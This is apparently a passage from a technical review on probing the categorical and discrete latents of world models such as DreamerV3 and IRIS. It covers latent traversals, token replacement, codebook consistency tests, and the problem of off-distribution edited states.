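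A continuous latent can also move by 0.01 and stay close to the base state, whereas a categorical edit always replaces one category with another. The observer therefore can't increase the size of an edit gradually to find where an image starts to break down.

A model with both kinds of latent may also neglect its categories. Dupont (2018), in *Learning Disentangled Joint Continuous and Discrete Representations*, built such a model, JointVAE. For MNIST it had ten continuous latents and one categorical latent with ten categories. In early experiments it ignored the categorical latent, and when Dupont gradually raised a shared limit on information, the continuous latents took all of it. The final loss gave each kind its own target:

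$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x \mid z, c)] - \gamma \, |\text{KL}_z - C_z| - \gamma \, |\text{KL}_c - C_c|$$

Here $z$ is the continuous part, $c$ is the categorical part, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty for missing a target. Dupont raised the target $C_c$ to the most information the categories could carry, which encouraged the model to use all ten categories. Dreamer has no such target for each categorical variable, so the continuous recurrent state could likewise carry the information instead, except for what is new in the current screen.

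JointVAE's traversals separated the digit's identity from features such as angle and stroke thickness. One row of the categorical traversal shows every digit once, in no useful order (2, 8, 9, 1, 6, 3, 5, 4, 7, 0). Dupont tried a wide range of settings but couldn't get the same separation from a β-VAE with only continuous latents.

A model whose traversals look well separated can still score lower on disentanglement than other models. On dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes, JointVAE was the only one of three models whose traversals showed all the information in four continuous latents and one categorical latent, which matches how the dataset was built. Yet its disentanglement score was 0.69, lower than those of two continuous models, β-VAE (0.73) and FactorVAE (0.82). In the traversal figure, the categorical latent's row repeats every three images because the latent has three categories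 and the row has more than three images. This repetition doesn't mean that the shapes form a cycle.

The effect of one latent can also depend on the category of another. *Discond-VAE* (2020) describes a model with some continuous latents for features that exist in only one class of object. Changing those latents in images of the other class had little effect or an irrelevant one. Someone who started from an image of the wrong class could therefore conclude that such a latent was unused.

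### Directions and curved paths found by search

If a feature doesn't correspond to a single coordinate, the observer can search for a direction that changes it. To follow a straight path, the observer adds multiples of a fixed vector $a$ to the latent. If $a$ has only one nonzero entry, this is an ordinary continuous traversal. Otherwise, several coordinates change together. Some methods use human labels to find $a$. SeFa, which is unsupervised, uses eigenvectors computed from the first weight matrix that multiplies the latent.

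Song, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Traversals in Generative Models as Potential Flows*, allow the path to bend. They use a potential, a function $u(z, t)$ that assigns a number to each latent $z$ at each time $t$ along the path. Its gradient $\nabla_z u$ points in the direction of steepest increase. Starting from a latent $z_0$, each step follows the gradient at the current point:

$$z_t = z_{t-1} + \nabla_z u^k(z_{t-1}, t-1)$$

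The index $k$ selects one of several potentials, each a small neural network that defines its own path. If the potential $u$ is linear in $z$, its gradient is the same everywhere and the path is straight. Otherwise the gradient can change with position and time, so a path may start mainly along one coordinate and turn towards others.

For a pretrained generator, the search leaves the generator's weights unchanged and trains the potentials with four requirements:

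- Each potential should approximately satisfy the wave equation, $\partial^2 u / \partial t^2 = c^2 \nabla_z^2 u$, where $c$ is a learned wave coefficient.
- The gradient should be close to zero at $t = 0$.
- A step along the path should change the image substantially.
- A classifier that receives two successive images should be able to tell which potential produced them.

The last requirement stops the potentials from all learning the same change, and encourages each one to have a consistent effect.

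Song and colleagues compared their paths, called potential flows, with straight paths from SeFa and mildly curved ones from WarpedSpace. Their main score measures how well a simple classifier, trained on a small share of image pairs, identifies the path behind a new pair. On the face generator StyleGAN2, potential flows scored 48.5%, against 39.2% for SeFa and 36.3% for WarpedSpace. On digits from a VAE, they scored 17.4%, against 12.8% for a linear version of the method. This evidence is favorable but partly circular, because the training also rewarded paths that a classifier could tell apart.

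A separate test correlated progress along each path with facial attributes. The potential-flow path for age correlated mostly with age (0.87), whereas SeFa's age path correlated more with identity (0.47) than with age (0.25). But the potential-flow path for pitch, the up-and-down tilt of the head, correlated more with gender (0.45) than with pitch (0.25). The method also did poorly on rotations, which Song and colleagues attribute to the fact that the gradient of a potential has no curl, so the flow can't circulate.

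These paths don't transfer directly to Dreamer's categorical latent, because adding a gradient to a one-hot row makes it no longer one-hot. An observer could instead search the continuous recurrent state, which a categorical traversal leaves fixed. Even if the search found a combination of coordinates that produces a consistent visible change, that wouldn't show that the trained model has a separate variable for the change, because the search itself chose the combination.

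### Replacing a token in one image region

In the Atari agent IRIS, the 16 tokens of a frame form a 4-by-4 grid, so each token corresponds to a region of roughly 16 by 16 pixels. Lu's edit replaces one token with another of the 512 codebook entries and keeps the other 15. One base frame therefore allows

$$16 \times 511 = 8{,}176$$

single changes, compared with 992 for a Dreamer model with 32 variables of 32 categories. Two positions at once allow about 31 million.

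In IRIS, a token's position shows where to expect a change, although the decoder combines neighboring positions, so the effect can cross a region's border. A Dreamer variable has no assigned position, so changing one can move the ball, change the score and darken the background at once. If its effect is confined to one corner, the model learned that restriction, whereas in IRIS the restriction comes largely from the architecture.

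Position also limits what replacing a single token can do. Moving a ball from one region to another generally requires two edits, one to remove it from the old region and one to draw it in the new one. Making only the first edit may leave no ball, and making only the second may produce two. A model may therefore represent a feature well and still produce a strange image after one edit, because the feature spans several tokens.

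Because all 16 positions share a codebook, an observer can insert the same token at each one and check whether it decodes to a similar pattern every time. Dreamer's separate lists of categories don't allow this test. No recurrent state can conflict with the edit, though the new token may not fit with its neighbors.

### A quantized latent with ordered values

Some discrete latents do have an order. In *Associative Latent DisentAnglement* (ALDA), which builds on latent quantization, each latent has its own codebook of single numbers, and the model replaces the encoder's output with a number from that codebook. Because 0.3 lies between 0.2 and 0.4, the order of a row of images decoded from these values has a meaning. The discrete VAE of Friede and colleagues also orders its categories.

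Batra and Sukhatme (2025), in *Zero shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation*, trained ALDA on simulated robots learning to move. They swept one of its 12 latents at a time from the lowest to the highest value in its codebook, with the others fixed. Each latent tended to change one aspect of the robot, such as the orientation of the torso or the angle of the left hip. They point out that many different sets of independent latents can fit the same images, so a row of decoded images in which only one aspect changes doesn't show that the model has found the true factors.

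In *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation*, Batra and Sukhatme (2025) combined ALDA with a policy that imitates demonstrations, for use on a real robot arm. This version, ALDA-DP, had 20 latents with 20 values each and learned from 200 demonstrations of the arm picking up a red cube. For the traversal, they took a recorded image, swept one latent from −1 to 1 and decoded the results. Sweeping one latent moved the cube sideways across the table. When they swept another, the cube was either on the table or in the gripper, and no image showed it in between.

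They offer two explanations for the jump. The discrete latent may cause it directly, or training the policy may have made the representation emphasize the moments before and after the lift, because those matter most for choosing an action. They ran no experiment to separate these explanations, but one could train the same autoencoder without the policy's gradients, and then train a continuous version with them. Every latent had 20 values but only some of the rows had jumps, which suggests that discreteness alone isn't enough to cause one.

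A jump between neighboring images is more informative in the ALDA-DP row than in a Dreamer traversal. Neighboring images in the ALDA-DP row come from neighboring numbers, so a jump shows an abrupt response to a small change. The sweep has its own weakness, because its evenly spaced steps can fall between codebook values, where the decoder had little training.

The traversals gave no numerical measure of disentanglement, and another result from the same work suggests some features remained mixed. When Batra and Sukhatme changed the color of the table in simulation, performance almost collapsed. They suspected that the model hadn't separated the table's color from the object's, because the two had never varied independently in training.

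### Stepping through latent actions

A latent action is a code for how one frame changes into the next. Genie, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024, learned eight such codes from videos of platform games without a record of the player's button presses. During training, an encoder receives past frames and the next frame, and represents the change with one of the eight codes. After training, a user chooses the code, and the model generates the next frame.

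An observer steps through the codes by keeping the earlier frames and the random numbers fixed, trying each of the eight codes, and comparing the predicted continuations. If one code means "move right", it should move the character right from many starting frames. The images will differ from one starting frame to another, so the observer has to compare the changes between frames.

*WALA*, a robot-learning system by Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), shows why the starting frame matters. Its encoder summarizes the differences between the current observation and four future ones in a latent action. Its decoder takes the latent action and the current observation, predicts the differences and adds them to the current features. WALA's latent actions are continuous, but two related systems, LAPA and Moto, use discrete codes.

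A Dreamer variable helps describe the current moment, and Dreamer receives the agent's real action separately. Setting that variable to category 7 twice has the same effect as setting it once, whereas choosing the latent action "move right" twice in Genie should move the character twice. Latent-action traversals test predicted changes, while a categorical traversal at a single time step tests only how the decoder draws a state.

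### Adding categories after training

A researcher can also impose categories on a continuous latent after training. Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, did this with V-JEPA 2, a video model that predicts representations and has no image decoder. Liu froze the model and trained a small quantizer on its outputs from 48 videos. The quantizer projected each output vector into a smaller space and assigned it to the nearest of eight codebook entries. Each video's symbol was the entry assigned most often among its 1,568 vectors.

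There was no decoder, so Liu compared how often each symbol occurred in different kinds of video. Five of the eight symbols remained in use, and the same one was the most common in every category of action. All the archery videos and about 90% of the bowling videos received it. The largest contrast was with marching, where about 70% of the videos received it and the rest received one of two other symbols.

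Liu reports that these differences are highly significant, with a p-value of about 0.0001 for archery against bowling. But each category had at most ten videos, so a difference of 10% is about one video. If each video counts once, a chi-squared test on ten videos against nine gives a p-value of about 0.3, and the marching comparison gives about 0.17. So the evidence that the symbols distinguish the actions is weak.

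The categories also depended on the quantizer's settings. With two of the three settings Liu tried, the quantizer stopped using most of its codebook. Averaging the vectors within each time step before quantizing them reduced the share of entries in use from 62.5% to 5%. In DreamerV2 and DreamerV3, by contrast, the categories are part of the model, and its decoder and dynamics were trained to use them. Categories added afterwards describe groups of latent vectors that the original model was never trained to treat as units. Even with a decoder, replacing a vector with the center of its group would discard the differences within the group, so the image could change for reasons unrelated to the chosen category.

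### The methods compared

| Method | What the observer varies | What stays fixed | Are the steps ordered? | What the output can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical traversal in DreamerV2 or DreamerV3 | One categorical variable | $h$ and the other variables | No | The decoder's response at one base state |
| InfoGAN's categorical code | One code, through all its categories | The noise and the other codes | No | Whether a category has a similar effect with different noise |
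| β-VAE traversal | One continuous latent, over a chosen range | The other latents | Yes | The effect of moving along one axis |
| JointVAE traversal | One continuous or categorical latent | The other latents | Only for continuous latents | Which features each kind of latent controls |
| Potential flow | The whole latent, along a learned path | The generator's weights and the chosen potential | Yes, by time along the path | A visible change that may involve many coordinates |
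| Token replacement in IRIS | The token at one position | The other 15 tokens | No | The effect in and around one image region |
| ALDA-DP traversal | One latent, over a range of numbers | The other latents | Yes | Whether the image changes gradually or abruptly |
| Latent actions in Genie | The code for the next change | The frames so far | No | The predicted next frame under each code |
| Discretization of V-JEPA 2 after training | The kind of video | The encoder and the trained quantizer | No | Differences in how often symbols occur, without images |

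## What has been found in trained world models?

No published study appears to step the categorical variables of a trained DreamerV2 or DreamerV3 through their categories and report what the decoder outputs. The closest work is Lu's 2025 bachelor's thesis at RWTH Aachen University, which replaced tokens in IRIS, an Atari agent that encodes each frame as 16 codebook tokens. Other researchers have examined IRIS with different tools or studied recurrent models with continuous latents. These studies give some idea of what a Dreamer traversal would show, but each differs from one in important ways.

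### Which tokens record an object's position?

Lu trained IRIS on Breakout, Chopper Command, Demon Attack and Pong, partly because their screens are simple. Lu's agents scored below the published results in Breakout (72 against 84) and Pong (12.0 against 14.6), and above them in the other two games. Lu then recorded 100 episodes of each game and used OCAtari, a software library that reads objects' positions from the game's memory, to get the true position of every object in every frame.

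Lu tested in two ways whether a fixed subset of the 16 token positions is enough to determine an attribute, such as where the ball is.

The first test used groups of frames that differ in only one attribute. For the ball in Breakout, a group contains frames with the bat in the same place and the same bricks standing. Nearly all the tokens differ even between such frames, so a list of changed tokens couldn't show which ones moved the ball. Lu therefore built an interactive tool for what the thesis calls directed perturbation. It compares two frames from a group and shows a checkbox at each position where their tokens differ. Ticking a box replaces the first frame's token with the second frame's, and the decoder redraws the image. As the user goes from no boxes ticked to all of them, the image changes from the first frame's reconstruction to the second's, and the user can see which replacements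 move the ball and which barely change anything.

Unlike a traversal, this procedure inserts only tokens that a real frame had at the same position. The intermediate codes, which combine tokens from both frames, may still be ones that the model never produces.

There were too many pairs of frames to check by hand, so Lu automated part of the work. Lu sorted the codebook vectors into 25 to 37 clusters per game, assuming that similar vectors decode to similar images, then counted how often each position's token moved from one cluster to another within a group of frames. To choose the clustering algorithm, Lu used the checkbox tool and scored each candidate by eye from 0 to 4 on how well changes between clusters matched visible changes in the image. The chosen algorithms averaged about 3.4 to 3.6 in three of the games but only 1.4 in Demon Attack, so the counts for that game are especially uncertain.

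The second test used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Lu trained forests on 80% of the frames to predict an object's position from the 16 tokens. On the remaining frames, Lu shuffled the tokens at one token position and measured how much the prediction error rose. A large rise means the forest relied on that token position. Lu did this once with all recorded frames and once with only the frames from the matched groups.

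The table lists the positions that each test picked out, numbered from 0 to 15.

| Attribute | Frequent changes between clusters | Forest, all frames | Forest, matched groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, ball | 12, 13, 14, 15 | 8 | 8 |
| Chopper Command, player | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Demon Attack, player | 1, 4, 5, 6, 7, 11, 12 | 15 | 13 |
| Pong, player's bat | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 3, 7 | 1 |
| Pong, opponent's bat | 4, 5, 8, 9, 12, 13 | 12 | 8 |

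The two tests partly agree in Pong and have no position in common in the other three games. In Pong, if the positions run row by row from the top left of the 4-by-4 grid, 3, 7, 11 and 15 form the right-hand column, where the player's bat moves, and the positions for the opponent's bat are all in the left half. The forest also selected different positions for four of the five attributes when its training frames changed.

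Lu traces much of the disagreement to image size. IRIS shrinks each screen to 64 by 64 pixels, which turns Breakout's tiny rectangular ball into a smudge whose shape and color vary from frame to frame. Some tokens encode those variations, so a change of cluster can reflect a slight change in the ball's appearance rather than its position. Lu also suspects that the matched groups contain too little variety for a forest trained on them to work well on other frames.

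The tests also measure different things. Counting changes picks up every token that varies with the ball, including redundant ones, while shuffling measures how much the forest's predictions depend on each token. If positions 8 and 12 both record the ball's height, shuffling either one may do little damage, because the forest can use the other. The forest may also have trouble using information that a position does hold, because Lu used the scikit-learn library, whose forests treat each input as an ordered number, and token numbers have no order.

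Neither test identifies the set of positions that determines an attribute. Lu considers the forest results more favorable to the hypothesis but thinks they need validation, and proposes training predictors on different subsets of the positions and comparing their errors.

### What replacing one token changes

Lu also replaced single tokens, decoded the result, and subtracted the decoded reference frame. This is the closest published equivalent of a categorical traversal. In the main example, Lu inserted token 191 at position 8 into Breakout base frames from three different groups.

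In the first base frame, the token moved the player's bat, and the difference image shows the bat at both its old and new positions. In the second, the token also changed the area around the ball, but only one ball-shaped patch appeared. Moving the ball would have produced two patches, so Lu concludes that position 8 doesn't control the ball's position alone. In the third, the ball-shaped patch was somewhere else. The same token at the same position had different effects because the other 15 tokens were different.

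Position 8 was also the forest's most important position for predicting the ball, and it ranked first again when Lu ran the same analysis for the bat. Someone who saw only one of these results could have labeled position 8 "the ball token" or "the bat token".

A token can evidently affect pixels outside its own region, since position 8 is at the left of the third row in row-by-row numbering, while Breakout's bat moves along the bottom of the screen. This is possible because IRIS's decoder contains self-attention layers, which can combine information from distant parts of the grid.

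Lu draws three general conclusions from these images and from the checkbox tool. A single codebook vector tends to produce several local changes, often in more than one object. Other vectors influence its effect, and changing one attribute usually requires several vectors. These conclusions rest on inspection of examples. Lu doesn't report what share of tokens affect two objects, how often an effect changes with the base frame, or how often an attribute change requires several vectors.

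Lu also assembled codes from arbitrary tokens, including a code of 16 tokens that never occurred in the recorded frames, and the decoder still produced plausible Breakout screens. Lu infers that the decoder supplies most of the picture, such as the general layout of the game, while individual tokens make small adjustments to it. If so, a normal-looking background is little evidence of what the code contains. Single-token effects were also much harder to interpret when the base code was artificial, which is a practical reason to start a traversal from a real frame.

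### Whether a code marks the same thing in every frame

If a code stood for water, it should appear consistently with water across thousands of frames. Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) tested IRIS for this consistency in *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*. They trained an unmodified IRIS agent with 512 codes in Crafter, whose grid is made of materials such as grass, stone and water, and recorded 127,434 transitions over 714 episodes.

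They used Grad-CAM instead of traversals. Grad-CAM uses a network's activations and gradients to score how much each part of an image matters. For each code that the model selected in a frame, they masked all the other codes and applied Grad-CAM to the decoder's code inputs, which gave a heatmap over the frame. Then they cut out the areas with high scores and compared the crops that belonged to the same code.

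A heatmap marks the part of an existing frame that seems connected with a code, whereas a traversal shows what the decoder outputs after the code changes. The two can give different results. For example, a code that always makes its region slightly darker would have a consistent effect in a traversal, but its heatmap crops could show grass, stone or anything else.

Eaton and colleagues discarded about 90% of the heatmaps because they were zero everywhere, leaving 205,231 heatmaps from 477 codes. With 16 tokens per frame, that is about 1.6 usable heatmaps per frame on average. Standard Grad-CAM keeps only positive contributions, so a blank heatmap doesn't prove that a code had no effect on the image. The findings apply only to the roughly 10% of heatmaps that weren't blank.

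To compare the crops, they used ResNet50, an image classifier trained on the photographs of the ImageNet dataset. The network converts each crop into a vector $e_i$. The consistency of a code with $n$ crops is the average cosine similarity between its vectors and their mean $\bar{e}$:

$$s = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(e_i, \bar{e})$$

For most codes, $s$ was little higher than for crops taken at random. A few codes scored higher. Code 0 usually marked stone, code 360 grass, and code 46 the numbers in the player's inventory. Code 192 mostly marked water, though some of its crops showed something else.

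The measure overstates the consistency of rare codes, because each crop contributes to the mean it is compared with. Two unrelated crops, with vectors of equal length at right angles, would each have a similarity of 0.71 to their mean. Because this bias raises scores, it can't explain the negative result, but it does cast doubt on the highest scores. Eaton and colleagues partly addressed this by separately plotting the ten most consistent codes with at least 500 crops each, and only a handful of those formed clear clusters.

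A larger concern is that ResNet50 may not be able to tell Crafter's materials apart. It was trained on photographs, while a tile in Crafter's 64-pixel image is only about seven pixels wide. If the network converts most of these small crops into similar vectors, random crops will look almost as alike as crops of a single material. A consistent code would then barely exceed the baseline, so the score could understate how consistent the codes are. However, the network did separate some codes, and the printed samples for the less consistent ones also look mixed. Because Crafter records the material of every tile, a more direct test would be to count how many of code 192's crops contain water, without using ResNet50.

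Eaton and colleagues also checked whether pairs of codes are clearer than single ones. Codes 344 and 424 occurred together more than any other pair, at a rate of about 18%. When they did, each marked very consistent content, but every joint occurrence came from one episode, in which neighboring frames look alike anyway. That pair and the next most frequent one each appeared in only about 0.1% of the frames.

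They attribute the poor consistency to how IRIS is trained. IRIS learns to reconstruct the whole image from all the codes together, and its encoder is deep enough for every latent vector to depend on the whole image. Training therefore does not reward the model for assigning one object to one code. The information can still be present. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, used simple linear predictors to recover object positions and scores from IRIS's internal states in Breakout and Pong.

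### The case that discrete codes are interpretable

Several earlier papers are more optimistic about discrete codes. According to the review by Eaton and colleagues, some show that a whole combination of codes can identify a state consistently, and others use traversals or similar visual checks to assign meanings to particular codes. Eaton and colleagues object that this work rarely measures interpretability and often assumes that separated latents must be meaningful to people. They found no earlier study of whether discrete codes are interpretable in agents that learn with a world model.

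*Learning Disentangled Discrete Representations* (2023) contains one of the better visual examples, made by stepping through the categories of a variational autoencoder's categorical latents, as in a Dreamer traversal. Object color, object size, camera angle and background color each changed separately, and a user could pick the category for a desired image. The reconstructions were sometimes blurry, particularly in the object's shape.

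Unlike IRIS and Dreamer, that model was given information about the factors. Its training was semi-supervised, meaning that some of the images had labels for their factors. It also used the known number of values of each factor, such as two for object size, to set the number of categories. The example shows that a categorical variable can correspond neatly to a factor when training encourages it. This is compatible with the findings for IRIS, whose training includes no such encouragement.

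### Recurrent models with continuous latents

IRIS has no recurrent state, so its results can't show how a model like Dreamer divides information between memory and the current latent. A few studies have examined recurrent models more directly.

*Variational Causal Dynamics* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2022) compares two world models in a test where the true variables are known. Four particles move in two dimensions under springs and a force like the one between electric charges, so eight coordinates describe their positions. One model is a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), as in Dreamer. The other, Variational Causal Dynamics (VCD), gives each latent its own transition network and penalizes dependence on the other latents. Both models have 16 latents, which are Gaussian, not categorical.

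In one version of the test, the models received a linear mixture of the eight coordinates instead of an image. Lei and colleagues could then calculate how strongly each true coordinate $x_i$ responds to each latent $z_j$, averaged over the data:

$$J_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial z_j}\right|\,\right]$$

Changing one latent changed essentially one coordinate in VCD but several in the RSSM. This is the clearest numerical evidence that a standard recurrent world model can mix true variables within one latent, and it doesn't depend on interpreting decoded images.

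The mixing was milder in the image version, where Lei and colleagues moved along one latent at a time and decoded the results. In their main example, changing latent 6 moved only the blue particle in both models. The particle moved horizontally in VCD, but in a direction aligned with neither axis in the RSSM. The RSSM's latent therefore mixed the two coordinates of one particle without involving the other three particles. Both models started from the same pretrained autoencoder, which may be why latent 6 controlled the same particle in both.

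The slant resembles the rotated axes of a continuous VAE, which a single categorical variable can't have. In the study's equations, the decoder also receives only $z$ and not the recurrent state. The study supports the general point that learning to predict doesn't automatically align latents with true variables, but it can't be used to predict how badly a set of categorical variables would mix the true variables.

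In the short preprint *Distilling Symbols from Perceptual World Models*, Saldyt and Zand trained DreamerV3 in Crafter and compared its recurrent state $h$ with the game's record of the scene, such as which materials were present. They calculated the correlation between each entry of $h$ and each material. The materials were clearly represented, but each one correlated with many entries of $h$.

They then added a sparse autoencoder during training, which penalizes the model for activating many entries at once. With it, each material correlated mainly with a single entry. The agent's rewards were slightly lower, which they suspect happened because the penalty was too strong.

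The comparison is qualitative, based on two correlation plots with no summary measure of how spread out the representation is. Correlation can also mislead when materials occur together. If sand usually lies next to water, an entry that tracks only water will correlate with both. Saldyt and Zand set out to study both parts of the latent state, but the plots cover only $h$, so they don't show whether any category of $z$ corresponds to a material.

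The result still matters for traversals, since a variable in $z$ might seem unrelated to water only because $h$ supplies the information about water.

In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka (2025) looked for the parts of the network that store and use memory, and found subnetworks with as little as 0.16% of the parameters that kept full task performance. Sobotka describes the agent's memory representations as sparse. This does not contradict the spread-out correlations in Crafter, because the two studies measured different things, and a small subnetwork can still spread each material over many of the entries it uses. Sobotka also did not examine the categories of $z$.

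### A world model trained to separate its latents

Disentangled World Models (DisWM), by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), shows what traversals look like when a model is trained to separate its latents. The first model learns to predict videos of simulated robots whose colors vary, with a β-VAE term in its loss. A second world model then learns the robot task, with a similar loss term and another that keeps its latents close to the first model's. Each model has 20 such latents, all continuous.

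The published traversals show one attribute changing per row while the others stay the same. Some come from the video model, and others from the second model on a task where a robot arm pushes a cylinder to a target. Wang and colleagues judged the rows by eye and report no disentanglement score, so the separation is hard to compare with an ordinary Dreamer model's. They also found that the latents were entangled when the β-VAE term had too little weight, and that the reconstructed images got worse when it had too much.

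The separation seems to have helped the agent learn. Removing the β-VAE terms from both stages slowed learning when the system moved from videos of a walking robot to a running task. In another transfer to the same running task, DisWM scored 817 and DreamerV3 scored 662. This is weaker evidence that disentanglement helped, because DisWM had also learned from a dataset of a million video frames. Wang and colleagues note that disentangling becomes difficult in complex environments, and that backgrounds that change over time have yet to be explored.

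### Direct evidence on Dreamer's categories

Hafner and colleagues tried replacing DreamerV2's categorical variables with a larger number of binary ones, which they thought might encourage a more disentangled representation. The agent performed worse. They don't report measuring disentanglement in either version, so the experiment doesn't show which representation was more disentangled.

The most direct test of Dreamer's categorical latent is the edit in which Yao and colleagues replaced all of DreamerV3's prior scores with the posterior scores for the real image. They made the same kind of edit in STORM, a world model that also has a categorical latent but uses a transformer in place of the recurrent network. The immediate gains there were much larger:

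| Environment | Gain in DreamerV3 (percentage points) | Gain in STORM (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 2.7 | 8.3 |
| Cartpole | 0.5 | 12.1 |
| CoinRun | 1.1 | 6.2 |

One possible reason is that STORM's decoder reads only the categorical latent, while DreamerV3's also reads the unchanged $h$. If so, changing one category in DreamerV3 may often have little visible effect. But STORM's uncorrected images may also have been worse, leaving more to correct, because STORM received only eight real frames before it began predicting, while DreamerV3 received 64.

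Yao and colleagues also tested ten methods for finding a useful correction without access to the real image. In Crafter, the best improved DreamerV3's decoded frame by 0.3 points, about a ninth of the gain from the real scores. One method used a linear predictor of the scene's contents and shifted the scores in the direction that should produce the desired contents. It gained 0.28 points in Crafter and almost nothing in CoinRun, and it made Cartpole slightly worse. A small shift in the scores often leaves every sampled category unchanged, so a method can fail even if individual categories have clear meanings. These results are therefore only weak evidence that features don't correspond to simple directions in DreamerV3's scores.

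These experiments show that changes to the categorical latent affect DreamerV3's images, but not what any one variable or category does. Software is no longer the main obstacle to finding out, because the *WorldModelLens* toolkit of Challagundla and colleagues has an adapter for Dreamer and includes three standard disentanglement scores, although its published results are for a different model.

### How far the IRIS results carry over

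Some of the IRIS findings probably apply to Dreamer, because the likely cause is the same. Dreamer also learns to reconstruct the whole image from all its variables together, and nothing in that objective encourages it to give each object its own variable. Its encoder computes every categorical variable from features of the whole image, so Dreamer has at least as much opportunity as IRIS to mix several objects in one variable.

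Dreamer's decoder also combines all the variables with $h$ in nonlinear layers, so the effect of one category can depend on the others, as it did for token 191. It would be surprising if most of Dreamer's variables had a single effect that stayed the same at every base state.

The details may not carry over to Dreamer. The local effects that Lu saw in IRIS are due in large part to its grid of tokens, which Dreamer lacks. The share of consistent codes in Crafter was measured on one codebook of 512 entries, so it can't be used as an estimate for Dreamer's 32 separate lists of categories. All the IRIS evidence here also comes from a few visually simple games.

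Dreamer's loss includes KL terms that train it to predict the next frame. These can encourage separate factors in some environments, which could make its variables clearer. But $z$ also depends on $h$, which contains earlier observations and actions, and this could make the variables more confusing. The loss for IRIS's encoder and decoder has no term for predicting the next frame, because a separate transformer learns the dynamics. Lu suggests that IRIS's tokens may be easier to interpret because each frame's tokens come from that frame alone. Nobody appears to have measured whether the KL terms or the dependence on $h$ affects Dreamer's variables more.

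Lu's checkbox tool could help show how a Dreamer model records the position of the ball in an Atari game. Two frames may differ only in the ball's position, but the model would normally reach them through different histories and so have a different $h$ for each. The tool would therefore need a new checkbox for $h$, alongside one for each categorical variable that differs. If switching $h$ alone moved the ball, a traversal of $z$ could miss most of what the model records about its position. If the ball moved only after several variables in $z$ had changed, Dreamer would share the pattern that Lu found in IRIS.

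## Are the altered states ones the model would ever produce?

A categorical traversal, unlike Lu's checkbox tool, tries every category of a variable in one base state, including categories that don't fit the rest of that state. Many of the resulting states are therefore off-distribution, meaning they are unlike the latent states that occur in training or in the model's own predictions. The decoder still turns each one into an image, which may look normal.

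### Variables whose values go together

A Dreamer model draws its categorical variables independently, but the same screen and the same $h$ determine the probabilities for all of them. If two variables both record where the ball is, a screen with the ball on the left makes "left" likely for both. Across many screens, the share of states in which variable A has category $a$ and variable B has category $b$ is

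$$p(a, b) = \mathbb{E}_{h,x}\left[\, q(a \mid h, x)\; q(b \mid h, x) \,\right]$$

This average of products generally differs from the product of the averages, $p(a)\,p(b)$. In this made-up example, A and B both record the ball's horizontal position in Pong. The table shows how often each pair of categories occurs in 1,000 recorded frames.

| | B = 1 (left) | B = 2 (middle) | B = 3 (right) | Total |
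|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 (left) | 380 | 20 | 0 | 400 |
| A = 2 (middle) | 10 | 380 | 10 | 400 |
| A = 3 (right) | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 390 | 400 | 210 | 1,000 |

Every category is common on its own, but a traversal of A that starts from A = 1, B = 1 reaches A = 3, B = 1, which never occurs. If A and B were unrelated, about 78 of the 1,000 frames would have that combination. Traversing A from all 1,000 frames would create 2,000 altered states, exactly half of them combinations missing from the recording. In a real model, the new category has to fit 31 other variables instead of one.

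The model's own predictions can also break the pattern. Suppose that just before a serve, $h$ leaves the ball's position as uncertain as it is in the table. At best, the prior gives A and B the probabilities in the "Total" column and row, and it then combines A = 3 with B = 1 in 7.8% of imagined states. Hafner and colleagues accepted a prior of this kind because sampling from it is fast, and they rely on the representation loss to make the codes predictable enough for it. *Masked Generative Priors Improve World Models Sequence Modelling Capabilities* (2024) instead replaces the usual prior with a network that fills in some variables given $h$ and the others.

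In imagination, the model can produce an altered state that the encoder never produces from a real screen. This matters for the decoded image because the decoder trains only on states from the encoder.

### When the recurrent state holds the old situation

A traversal doesn't change $h$, so $h$ still describes the old situation. DreamerV2's training makes the decoded image depend heavily on $h$. According to Hafner and colleagues, the KL loss encourages the model to reuse information from earlier steps when it reconstructs the image.

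If $h$ indicates that the ball is on the left and the edited variable indicates the right, a short calculation for DreamerV3 shows which of them the decoder should follow. Suppose each variable has 32 categories, the encoder network is certain about A on every screen, and $h$ is wrong about the ball's side in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. In training, the decoder receives "left" from $h$ and "right" from A for one of two reasons. Either the ball really is on the right and $h$ is wrong, or the ball is on the left and the uniform 1% in the sampling has produced "right" by accident, which has a probability of 0.01/32. Training on squared error favors the average of all the images that fit the input. The ideal decoder would therefore draw the ball on the right with this share of its full brightness:

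$$\frac{0.9903\,\varepsilon}{0.9903\,\varepsilon + 0.0003125\,(1-\varepsilon)}$$

The rest of the brightness goes to a ball on the left. If variable B also records the side and is still set to "left", its evidence cancels A's.

| How often $h$ is wrong | Does another variable still indicate "left"? | Brightness of the ball on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of cases | No | 98% |
| 0.01% of cases | No | 24% |
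| 2% of cases | Yes | 2% |

A trained decoder only approximates this ideal, but the calculation explains why changing a variable that records the ball's position may not move the ball in the decoded image. The ideal decoder favors $h$ once $h$ is wrong less than about once in 3,200 cases. If a second variable repeats the information, the ideal decoder favors $h$ even when $h$ is much less reliable. DreamerV2 doesn't add the uniform 1%, so its decoder is trained on far fewer such accidents, and its response to a conflict is harder to predict.

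*Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* shows this division of labor in another design. Its model, Δ-IRIS, gives the decoder past frames and actions along with a few tokens for the current frame. The paper compares two imagined sequences in Crafter with the same first frame and actions, one using tokens from the trained transformer and the other using random tokens. With random tokens, the landscape, the player's movements and the inventory were still correct, and the player still cut down a tree and built a table at the same steps. However, cows appeared and vanished incoherently, and the health indicators were wrong. Someone who looked only at the landscape would have wrongly concluded that the tokens had no effect.

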